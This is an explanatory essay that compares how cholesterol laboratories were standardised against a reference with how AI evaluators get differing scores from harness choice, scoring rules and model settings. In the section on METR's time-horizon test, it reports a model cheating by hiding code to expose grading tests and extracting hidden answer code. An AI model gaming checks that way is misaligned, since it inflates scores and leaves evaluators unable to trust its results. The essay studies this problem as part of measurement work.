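The totals follow from the formula used for total cholesterol, since 4 + 1.96 × 4 = 11.8 and 5 + 1.96 × 4 = 12.8. (In *ADLM guidance document on the measurement and reporting of lipids and lipoproteins*, Cao, Donato and colleagues (2024) give the HDL total as 15 percent in the text and 12 percent in a table. Neither fits the separate limits.)

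Meeting the LDL goal was hard because most laboratories did not measure LDL at all. They calculated it with an equation that Friedewald published in 1972:

$$\text{LDL} = \text{total cholesterol} - \text{HDL} - \frac{\text{triglycerides}}{5}$$

The equation calculates LDL cholesterol by subtracting HDL cholesterol and one-fifth of triglycerides, an estimate of the cholesterol in VLDL, from total cholesterol. A person with a total of 220 mg/dL, HDL of 50 and triglycerides of 150 has an LDL of 140. But the result includes the random error of all three tests. If a laboratory just met the CV goals of 3 percent for total cholesterol, 4 for HDL and 5 for triglycerides, the tests would contribute errors of 6.6, 2.0 and 1.5 mg/dL. Combined as independent errors, these come to about 7.1 mg/dL, or 5 percent of 140, so the laboratory could meet every goal for the components and miss the one for LDL.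 The equation also requires the patient to have fasted, and it fails when triglycerides are high.

*Dyslipidemia Assessed in Pediatric Patients* (2025) recounts that the program's 1995 recommendations therefore called for methods that would measure LDL directly.

### Measuring a fraction without separating it

Miida dates the first direct HDL test to 1994 and the first direct LDL test to 1998. A direct test uses chemicals to separate HDL or LDL cholesterol from the rest inside the analyser. *Evaluation of different formulas for LDL-C calculation* describes an LDL test in which magnesium and two sugar-based compounds slow the reaction of the cholesterol in VLDL and chylomicrons, while a polymer shields the cholesterol in HDL. The usual cholesterol enzymes then react mainly with the remaining cholesterol, which should be LDL cholesterol.

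Each manufacturer chose its own combination of chemicals, and none of them blocks or exposes a class of particle perfectly. Suppose a test picks up 95 percent of the cholesterol in LDL and 30 percent of the cholesterol in VLDL. (The percentages are invented.) A healthy person with 120 mg/dL in LDL and 20 in VLDL gets

$$0.95 \times 120 + 0.30 \times 20 = 120$$

This result is correct because the two errors cancel. A person with the same LDL but 80 mg/dL in VLDL gets 114 + 24 = 138, which is 15 percent too high. If the manufacturer lowers the calibrator's value until this second result is correct, the healthy person's result falls to 104, which is 13 percent too low. Therefore, no calibrator value gives correct results for both people.

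Comparing a test with the reference method is enough to correct it if it reads 5 percent high on everybody, but not if it responds to something else in some people's blood, because the size of that error varies from person to person. This error occurs in patients' own fresh samples, unlike a matrix effect, which comes from processing control serum. To fix it, the manufacturer has to change the reagent.

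Certification hardly detects the problem because the LDL protocol, like the one for total cholesterol, excludes specimens known to interfere with the instrument, such as those with very high triglycerides. The imaginary test above would easily pass if its maker sent in serum from people with ordinary VLDL.

There is evidence that real tests differ in this way. *Differential reactivities of four homogeneous assays for LDL-cholesterol in serum* (Yamashita, Kawase and colleagues) found that four direct tests differ in how they respond to intermediate particles and to small, dense LDL. Yano, Matsunaga and colleagues (2019) ran two direct tests on 198 leftover serum samples with raised triglycerides and singled out 32 with discrepant results.

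### Miller's comparison

The most influential test of direct methods came from a group that included several of CDC's reference chemists. Miller, Myers and colleagues (2010), in *Seven Direct Methods for Measuring HDL and LDL Cholesterol Compared with Ultracentrifugation*, ran HDL and LDL reagents from seven manufacturers and one distributor on the same model of analyser, following each manufacturer's instructions, and compared the results with the reference procedures. They used fresh, never-frozen serum from 37 people without disease and 138 with disease, mostly heart disease or abnormal blood fats.

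The average bias of the LDL tests ranged from 6.8 percent low to 1.1 percent high in the healthy group, and from 11.8 percent low to 4.1 percent high in the diseased group. A calibration error alone would have been the same in both groups, so the wider range in the diseased group has to come from the samples. The study used one model of analyser, which also rules out differences between machines.

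These averages can also hide larger errors in individual patients' results. Cao and colleagues report that every direct LDL method missed the 12 percent total error goal on the samples from people with abnormal blood fats. They warn that direct HDL tests have the same difficulty with such samples.

This caused particular trouble in Japan, where companies had developed the direct LDL tests. Japanese guidelines had made LDL the basis for diagnosis in 2007, and national health check-ups had included it since 2008. Miida writes that Miller's results caused "a great deal of confusion". In 2012 the Japanese guidelines told doctors to go back to the Friedewald equation.

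### Were the samples fair?

Schaefer and colleagues argued that the comparison was biased against direct tests because the diseased group was more likely to include people with very high triglycerides or rare inherited disorders of the kind often seen at the National Institutes of Health. Miida made the same complaint about rare disorders. In reply to Schaefer and colleagues, Miller and colleagues said their study had tested whether the direct methods agreed with the best available reference procedure.

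The reply is fair but incomplete, because the mix of samples does affect the size of the error. Miller's group used error component analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of the disagreement varies from one person's serum to the next. In a report to Japan's health ministry, Miida (三井田) pointed out that a lopsided choice of samples can strongly affect the results of this analysis. A clinic that sees few rare disorders would find smaller errors than Miller's figures suggest. But doctors measure LDL most often in people with abnormal blood fats, so leaving them out would be a worse mistake than including too many.

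Japanese medical societies and the reagent industry's association ran their own comparison on fresh serum from healthy people and patients with common diseases. In the results, reported in 2012, most of the 12 direct LDL tests agreed well with the reference procedure in healthy people, but some read too high. As a result, some companies stopped selling their reagents, some improved them and others changed the values of their calibrators. Only four companies went on making their own direct LDL tests, and the rest sold reagents from those four.

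The group evaluated the four remaining tests again in a study published in 2017, this time including people who had recently eaten. Of the 59 healthy participants and 109 with disease, about 43 in each group gave blood after a meal. All four tests met the program's goals for CV and total error in both groups, and errors were similar whether or not people had fasted. Miida considers the tests accurate enough for clinical use.

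That conclusion depends on how one calculates total error. The group did it both with the routine formula and with Miller's error component analysis, and the second method gave values up to 4.4 times as large. The routine formula leaves out any error that belongs to one person's blood. Take a test with no average bias and a CV of 2 percent, whose results also miss by an extra amount that varies between people with a standard deviation of 6 percent. The routine formula gives a total error of 1.96 × 2 = 3.9 percent. With the variation between people included, the total is

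$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2^2 + 6^2} = 12.4 \text{ percent}$$

This test meets the LDL goal by a wide margin on one calculation and misses it on the other. The larger error applies to an individual patient, who gets one result from their own blood.

There is still a good case for direct tests, which run on ordinary analysers with no preparation. Separating HDL by repeated ultracentrifugation takes several days, and even the older precipitation methods needed manual work that limited laboratories to small numbers of samples. Direct tests are also precise. The LDL test described above had a CV of 2.1 to 2.3 percent between runs, about half the limit. Cao and colleagues accept that direct tests for both fractions meet the goals on most samples from people with typical blood fats.

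### Results since 2020

The survey that Ćwiklińska and Fijałkowska analysed used fresh serum from 34 single donors and collected 1,495 results, nearly all from direct tests. Among the four main manufacturers' tests, Roche's usually gave the lowest results and Abbott's the highest. The table shows their differences from the consensus of all the methods, converted to mg/dL.

| Serum samples | Average LDL | Roche | Abbott | Gap as a share of LDL |
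|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low LDL (6) | 55 | −5 | +7 | 21% |
| Higher LDL, lower triglycerides (20) | 132 | −5 | +7 | 10% |
| Higher LDL, high triglycerides (8) | 169 | −8 | +15 | 14% |

High triglycerides widened the gap, as the chemistry predicts, but it was already 10 percent in ordinary samples. CDC's limits would permit most of that gap. An LDL test can pass with an average bias anywhere from 4.4 percent low to 5.1 percent high, so two certified tests could differ by 9.5 percent.

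The gap in the low-LDL samples is more worrying for patients. A calibration error shrinks in proportion to the concentration, so a gap of 12 mg/dL at 132 should fall to about 5 at 55, but it stayed at about 12. This may be because the tests pick up different amounts of cholesterol from other particles, which matters more when there is little LDL. The survey had no reference values, so it cannot show which manufacturer's results were more accurate.

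A patient whose LDL cholesterol is exactly 55 mg/dL, the strictest goal in the American guideline of March 2026, could get a result of about 50 from one manufacturer's test and appear to have met the goal, or 62 from another's and appear to need more treatment. CDC checks an LDL test's bias at 100, 130 and 160 mg/dL, so the guideline's two lowest goals, 70 and 55, are below that range.

### Proposals for doing better

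CDC has started to collect evidence on difficult samples. Since June 2018, manufacturers seeking an LDL certificate have had to send five additional specimens, including one from a person with diabetes, one from a person with cirrhosis and one from a person with triglycerides above 400 mg/dL. Under the 2023 protocol these specimens did not yet count towards certification, though CDC planned to add such samples to future assessments. Five specimens are too few to measure how much a test's errors vary between people, but they could expose a gross failure.

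Cao and colleagues suggest that laboratories may not need direct LDL tests. Newer equations estimate the cholesterol in VLDL better than the Friedewald equation, which divides triglycerides by five. Sampson and colleagues published one in 2020 that was fitted to beta-quantification results and works with triglycerides up to 800 mg/dL. For a patient with total cholesterol of 150 mg/dL, HDL of 40 and triglycerides of 300, the Friedewald equation gives an LDL of 50, below the goal of 55, while Sampson's gives 63, above it. Most clinical laboratories were still using Friedewald's equation in 2024, although Sampson's needs no extra measurement and no licence fee. No equation works for type III hyperlipidaemia, a disorder that affects about 0.6 percent of people and changes the make-up of their lipoprotein particles. Calculated LDL also depends on the HDL result, which usually comes from a direct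 test.

Miida's proposal to replace the Abell–Kendall method with mass spectrometry in the LDL and HDL programmes would make the reference easier to maintain. The change would not help with abnormal particles, because it affects only how chemists measure the cholesterol after separating it.

Lipoprotein(a) shows what a more thorough fix requires. Its distinguishing protein varies greatly in size between people because one segment repeats a different number of times. Routine tests use antibodies, and an antibody that attaches to the repeated segment gives a stronger signal for a larger protein. An international working group formed in the 1990s sent manufacturers a shared reference material, but the tests still disagreed because one material could not represent every size. In 2023 the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry endorsed a mass spectrometry method whose results do not depend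 on the protein's size. Miida's group has measured CDC serum samples with values assigned by that method, and he reports that the results strongly suggest standardisation is possible. Demand is growing because new drugs lower lipoprotein(a) by 80 to 90 percent, compared with at most 20 percent for existing ones.

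## Why do AI evaluators get different results for the same model?

An AI model's abilities are even less clearly defined than LDL cholesterol. To measure how good a model is at unfamiliar puzzles, for example, somebody must first decide which puzzles to use, what the model may look back at while it plays, and what counts as a solution. AI evaluators, the organisations that run such tests, often make these decisions differently, so their results for one model can differ much more than two laboratories' results for one tube of serum.

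### How an evaluator arrives at a score

An evaluation begins with tasks, such as exam questions, faulty software to repair or a simulated computer network to break into. A program called the harness presents each task to the model, collects its answers and carries out the actions it requests, such as running code. The harness also controls what the model can see of its earlier work, which matters a great deal on long tasks. A scoring rule then turns the record of the model's answers and actions into a number, such as the percentage of tasks solved.

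*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adds the model's settings to this list. A model's name doesn't fully identify what an evaluator tested, because the same model can run with or without tools, and with more or less "reasoning", the text it writes before it answers. The paper also recommends statistical analysis, because some of the difference between two scores may be random.

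Developers test their own models and publish the scores at launch. Governments have set up institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, which often gets access to models before the public does. Independent groups include METR, a nonprofit that measures how much work models can do on their own, and ARC Prize, a foundation that uses puzzles to compare AI with people.

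Even the independent groups depend on the developers. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had access for ten business days and used five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text.

### Two harnesses for one set of games

ARC Prize's test ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a model learns something new. The model plays simple turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players, who can solve all the games.

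OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company's researchers because the model had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. They read through its attempts, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of the moves with brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, so the model could no longer see its earliest moves.

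OpenAI built a harness that kept the model's reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the benchmark's public games, Sol scored 38.3 percent with this harness and 13.3 percent with the official one. Sol also wrote about a sixth as much text with OpenAI's harness.

A reader of the official results would have seen 7.8 percent for this model, and a reader of OpenAI's post 38.3. The harness accounts for most of the difference, since 25 of the 30 points separate two runs on the same public games. The other 5 or 6 points separate two scores from the official harness, so they probably come from a different selection of games, with some chance mixed in. (OpenAI doesn't state who ran the 13.3 percent test.)

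OpenAI had an interest in blaming the harness for an earlier model's poor score, but ARC Prize tested the idea itself when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the new model scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long histories. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

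| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores are the best result on each harness, and they come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points, because reasoning effort changes the score a lot on the Standard harness but very little on the Provider Adapter, where the model is already close to the maximum score. No single correction can therefore convert one harness's scores to the other's, whereas dividing by 1.016 would convert CDC's cholesterol scale to NIST's.

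Comparing scores across harnesses also exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, a rise of 92 points. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, or 55 points. That is still a very large improvement in one generation, but about 40 percent of the reported gain came from changing the harness.

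ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which conditions are fairer. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that is identical for every company's models, and believes a truly general AI should cope with it. OpenAI recommends the settings its customers get in its products. I think both positions are reasonable, because the harnesses measure different things. An identical harness puts some models at a greater disadvantage if one company has trained its models to rely on retained reasoning and another hasn't. But when each model runs with its maker's own features, the score reflects the model and those features together, much as a cholesterol result reflects the instrument, reagent and calibrator together. Some of the test equipment then comes from the company being tested, and ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

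ARC Prize now reports both, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains how the harnesses differ. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra used this to build a maze solver. ARC Prize warns that results from this harness describe the model and its tools combined, while its human players had no such help.

### What to do with a model that cheats

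Two evaluators could use the same harness and watch the same runs but publish different numbers because they score the runs differently. METR encountered an extreme case of this in June 2026.

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people about two hours. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than it had in any other public model on its usual harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

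| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, with three honest successes, four honest failures and three cheats. Its success rate is 30 percent if the evaluator counts the cheats as failures, 43 percent (three of seven) if the evaluator leaves them out, and 60 percent if the evaluator counts them as successes. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 percent, so this model's horizon is longer than these tasks if cheats count as successes, and shorter under the other two rules. Success usually falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate change in the success rate can change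 the horizon a lot.

None of the rules is clearly correct. Counting a cheat as a failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as a success credits the model with days of engineering when it only found the answer. Leaving cheats out works only if the remaining tasks resemble the ones where the model cheated. Here they didn't, and METR lost all its data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

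METR called none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The harness also matters, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats. Another evaluator might have seen less cheating with a stricter prompt, so its result would have depended less on how it scored the cheating.

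METR's scale also has a calibrator, the time people take to do each task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in those times. METR had averaged only the successful human attempts, and including the failed ones raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Sol's 11.3 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours.

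The doubling time for horizons, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A mislabelled scale shifts the horizons of old and new models by about the same proportion, so the growth rate barely changes. The calculation is one person's work, and he or she notes that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which the public data can't test.

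Scoring becomes harder still when no program can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's new measurements, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of these tasks, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, but staff at another organisation, with different ideas about what is useful, might have passed one or two.

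Evaluators can score even a simple right-or-wrong test in different ways. OpenAI reported in November that its newer GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a spreadsheet test on all five attempts. Another evaluator could use a less strict rule and average the five attempts. If the model got some questions right every time and the rest never, its average would also be 62.5 percent. If every question were equally hard, its average would be about 91 percent, because 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.625. The same strict score could therefore correspond to an average anywhere from 62.5 to about 91 percent.

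### Which version of the model?

The spreadsheet result comes from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), which also describes OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher, with Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113. The leaderboard excluded the other nine because a fallback model had done some of the work on them.

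The nine missing tasks could have changed Astra's 5.5-point lead. If Fable scored 40 percent on its 113 tasks, full marks on the missing nine would have raised its average by 4.4 points, and zeros would have lowered it by 3. Full marks would have closed most of the gap, but they seem unlikely on tasks that Fable's own safeguards or limits interrupted.

Safety filters can change how models rank. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test with tasks of up to eight hours in 11 fields. It ran each model in its maker's own agent software where it could, the opposite approach to ARC Prize's Standard harness. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second with 10.9 and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6. SemiAnalysis found that safety filters had held back Opus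 and Astra. When it excluded cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the fields where the filters intervened, Astra moved to first place.

SemiAnalysis and AISI used the name GPT-6 Astra for two rather different things. AISI tested the model with its safeguards off. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A business choosing which model to buy needs to know how the filtered version performs, while a government worried about attackers needs to know what the model could do if somebody got past the filters.

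### How much is luck?

The cases so far are striking and may not be typical. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 publicly reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, so there is usually no second result to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in 51.9 percent of cases.

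That sounds like proof that half of all evaluations depend on who runs them, but chance could produce a similar figure on small tests. Suppose two evaluators each run the same 100 tasks once, with identical methods, and the model has an even chance of solving each task. The standard deviation of each score, in percentage points, is

$$100 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 5$$

The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If Reuel and colleagues' 5 percent means 5 points, the two evaluators' scores would differ by more than that about 48 percent of the time, compared with about 2.5 percent of the time with 1,000 tasks.

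Luck causes the largest differences between evaluators when a model has an even chance of solving every task. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others would get the same score from both evaluators, however few tasks there were. So the 51.9 percent reflects a mixture of luck and real differences in method, and the proportions depend on the size of the benchmarks. It also covers only a small group of models and benchmarks that several organisations chose to test, probably the popular ones.

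Evaluators can measure how much luck affects a score by running each test several times. Even with the scoring rule fixed, METR's interval for Sol's horizon runs from 5 to 40 hours. More runs, and especially more long tasks, would narrow that range, but they wouldn't settle whether a cheat should count as a success. ARC Prize's table gives one score for each setting and no interval, which makes it hard to interpret oddities such as Astra scoring 35.2 percent with no reasoning and 17.5 percent with a little. Luck can't plausibly explain the 80-point gaps between harnesses, however.

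### Efforts to bring evaluators together

The most direct way for evaluators to get matching results is to run the same program. AISI's Inspect, Stanford University's HELM and the research group EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness are all open-source evaluation software. Two organisations that use the same version, tasks and model settings should get results that differ only by chance. This agreement doesn't make the program a reference, because nobody has established that its results are the ones others should match. If the program discards a model's reasoning, everybody who uses it will get scores that understate how well the model works for its users.

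ARC Prize's Standard harness is closer to a reference implementation. The foundation publishes its testing code and policy, runs all companies' models the same way, and withholds the "semi-private" games used for its main scores. OpenAI could therefore compare its own harness with the official one on the public games and find a 25-point difference. But this arrangement covers only one benchmark, and since September ARC Prize has published two official scores for it.

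Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public collection of results, converts the output of Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness into one kind of record. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards on top of it so that readers can trace each score to what the evaluator ran. They give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The record shows that this score is accuracy on the advanced part of a subset called MATH-500, measured by the firm Artificial Analysis.

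In the collection, 96.5 percent of the measurements lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on a model, outside parties had recorded 16.6 percent of these settings and developers none. Better records would let readers separate differences in harness, settings and scoring, which is impossible for most published scores today. Evaluation Cards also flags cases where organisations report different results, but it has no reference for deciding which of them is right.

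A ten-member international network of government AI institutes has published three joint testing exercises. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The network reported that small differences in method could change the results, and so could the choice of company hosting the model. The hosting finding is useful because an evaluator might not think of the host as part of the test.

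A later exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud, such as phishing, and the tools for them. It also translated test data into Kiswahili, labelled it, and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models.

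They coded the roles of all ten institutes in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. The European Union's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. That role is the valuable one for finding out whether evaluators agree, because it shows whether somebody else can follow the instructions and get the same answer. Writing tasks for others to run, as Kenya did, makes a test broader but doesn't check anybody's results. The exercises can therefore bring institutes' methods into agreement, at least among those that run the models. But the exercises compare institutes with one another, and no institute holds a reference value that the rest must match.

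NIST, the agency at the top of the cholesterol system, has so far played a smaller part in AI. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its recommendations include documenting the test sets, metrics and tools used. This helps a second evaluator repeat a test, but the framework does not specify a harness or assign reference scores, so it supports agreement only indirectly. Reuel and colleagues are sceptical of frameworks and checklists in general, because they are laborious to fill in and leave each team with separate records that nobody can compare.

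In a November 2026 paper, Adan and colleagues examine what an evaluator needs to check anybody else's work. They call an evaluation independent if the evaluator can use its own judgement and publish its findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers. The evaluator must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep working over time. In 12 African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. The paper provides neither agreement between evaluators nor a reference to compare their results with, but both require several organisations that can run the same test, and so far there are few.

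A standard called AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for individual outside evaluations, including access to the model, enough time and computing power, and freedom over methods and conclusions. Two evaluators could both meet these conditions and still score the same model differently. But the standard can make evaluators more likely to publish honest results with enough detail for others to question.

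Evaluators cannot always publish that detail. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used inside information to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, citing the danger of helping other AI developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator's reading would have been most useful for that evidence.

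## Which parts of the cholesterol system could anchor AI evaluators?

AI evaluators have no agreed result to match, whereas cholesterol laboratories had CDC's. AI evaluation could adopt most of what CDC built around that result: a slow reference procedure, a few organisations that reproduce it, certificates for toolmakers, fresh samples and expiry dates. It could not adopt the definitive method at the top of the chain, because capability cannot be weighed as cholesterol can. A comparison that took 40 blood samples for cholesterol would also take more than a thousand tasks for AI.

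As far as is known, nobody has proposed copying CDC's whole arrangement for AI, so the parallels drawn here are inferences unless a named paper proposes them. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) make an argument similar in spirit in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, where they argue that calibration, uncertainty and traceability apply directly to AI systems that advise doctors. But they aim to make one system trustworthy, which doesn't give different evaluators a common scale.

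### Experts as the reference method

The AI counterpart of the Abell–Kendall method would be a reference implementation with a fixed harness, tasks and model settings, and human experts would score the answers. It would be too slow for everyday use, so evaluators would use it only to check faster methods.

One faster method is an "AI judge", a second AI model that marks the first one's answers. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared seven AI judges with a consensus of experts on university-level mathematical proofs, marked from 0 to 1. The experts' average mark was 0.795. The closest judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, averaged 0.830, which is 0.035 above the experts, and Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.901. Two evaluators who chose these two judges would therefore report average marks about 0.07 apart for the same proofs.

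Expert judgments also vary, as METR found with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults whose automatic grader runs tests on each repair, or "patch". For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68 percent of them.

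METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate scored 50 percent. After this correction, the automatic grader's pass rates were still about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers', compared with 35 points without it. METR doesn't interpret this gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had no chance to revise their work after a review.

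The 68 percent rate is based on only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 81 percent, which would put the model's corrected score between 42 and 63. METR notes that its intervals leave out this uncertainty.

Adding reviewers would reduce the scatter, but slowly. If all the human patches deserved acceptance and reviewers erred independently, a majority of three would accept 76 percent of them, and a majority of five would accept 81 percent. Clearer rules would probably help more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that experts write the scoring categories, apply them separately to fresh cases, and use their disagreements to find missing or ambiguous rules. The experts would repeat this until they agreed well enough for the decision at hand.

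Agreement is much easier on narrow questions. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), human annotators confirmed 98.5 percent of 457 verdicts by an AI judge on separate software tasks. However, confirming a verdict is easier than reaching one independently. The reviewers who checked 742 test transcripts in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) could also see the automatic scanner's output. CDC hid its serum values from laboratories to avoid this problem, and a reference panel would have to work without seeing the automatic verdicts.

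### A network, and certificates for toolmakers

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of government institutes, is the natural candidate for the role that CDC's reference laboratories play for cholesterol. In its pilot exercise, the network ran one model through two evaluation programs, Moonshot and Inspect, which is close to measuring one serum on two instruments.

The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and begun to write common rules. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) advises evaluators to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders whenever they compare models. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. It also recommends validating automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

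These rules are sensible, but unlike CDC's they set no limit on how far members' results may differ from a common result. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) also lists agent evaluations as outside the guidance, even though the choice of harness matters most for agents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agent evaluations.

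Certifying toolmakers makes as much sense for AI as it did for cholesterol, because many evaluators use the same few harnesses and graders. Each certificate would cover one version of a harness with one version of a grader, just as a cholesterol certificate covers a specific instrument, reagent lot and calibrator lot.

One published entry limit for AI judges shows how easily such a rule can miss bias. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) asks for at least 100 human-labelled examples and a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.6 between judge and experts. Kappa is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Suppose experts pass 50 percent of the answers, and the judge passes all of these and another 20 percent. The two agree on 80 percent of answers, chance alone would give 50, and kappa is exactly

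$$\frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.6$$

The judge meets the limit even with a bias of 20 points, so a certificate would need a separate limit on bias, as the cholesterol panel's total error goal did.

Toolmakers' incentives also differ, since a company that sells cholesterol analysers benefits from accurate readings, but an AI developer that supplies the harness for its own model benefits from high scores. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that an outside auditor run both the company's own setup and a standard one and report both scores. Companies would submit a nearly final model at least a week before release. ARC Prize already publishes two scores in this way, and certification could also report the measured difference between each developer's harness and the reference.

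### Fresh tasks and short certificates

Old public test items are the AI equivalent of processed serum, since a model trained on them may do better on them than on new tasks. NAAIMES therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private.

The models used for calibration also have to be up to date. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) argues that an update can change an AI system's style or behaviour in ways that affect how well a grader agrees with the reference, so it calls for a new calibration sample for every changed version.

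An old model can still serve as a control. If its developer has released its weights, evaluators can store it indefinitely, unlike CDC's frozen serum, and rerun it whenever they change a harness. But this would show only whether the harness still scores old models the same way. A harness that discards private reasoning might score the old model correctly but badly underrate a newer model that relies on that reasoning.

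CDC's certificates last two years, which would be much too long for AI, and a fixed schedule may be the wrong trigger for renewal. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) simulates an automated decision system at three levels of demand. The protocol doesn't score components that the system uses too rarely to test, and only 55 of 72 combinations of component and demand level passed that check. A fault detector with reference data from the middle level raised no false alarms in 15 trials on healthy systems at that level, but raised them in 15 of 15 and 14 of 15 trials at the other two. Because a change in demand alone can set off the detector, Zhu and Chang treat an alarm as a reason to rebuild the reference data. Their test showed that the rebuilding step runs, but didn't show that it fixes an outdated reference.

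### What calibration has achieved so far

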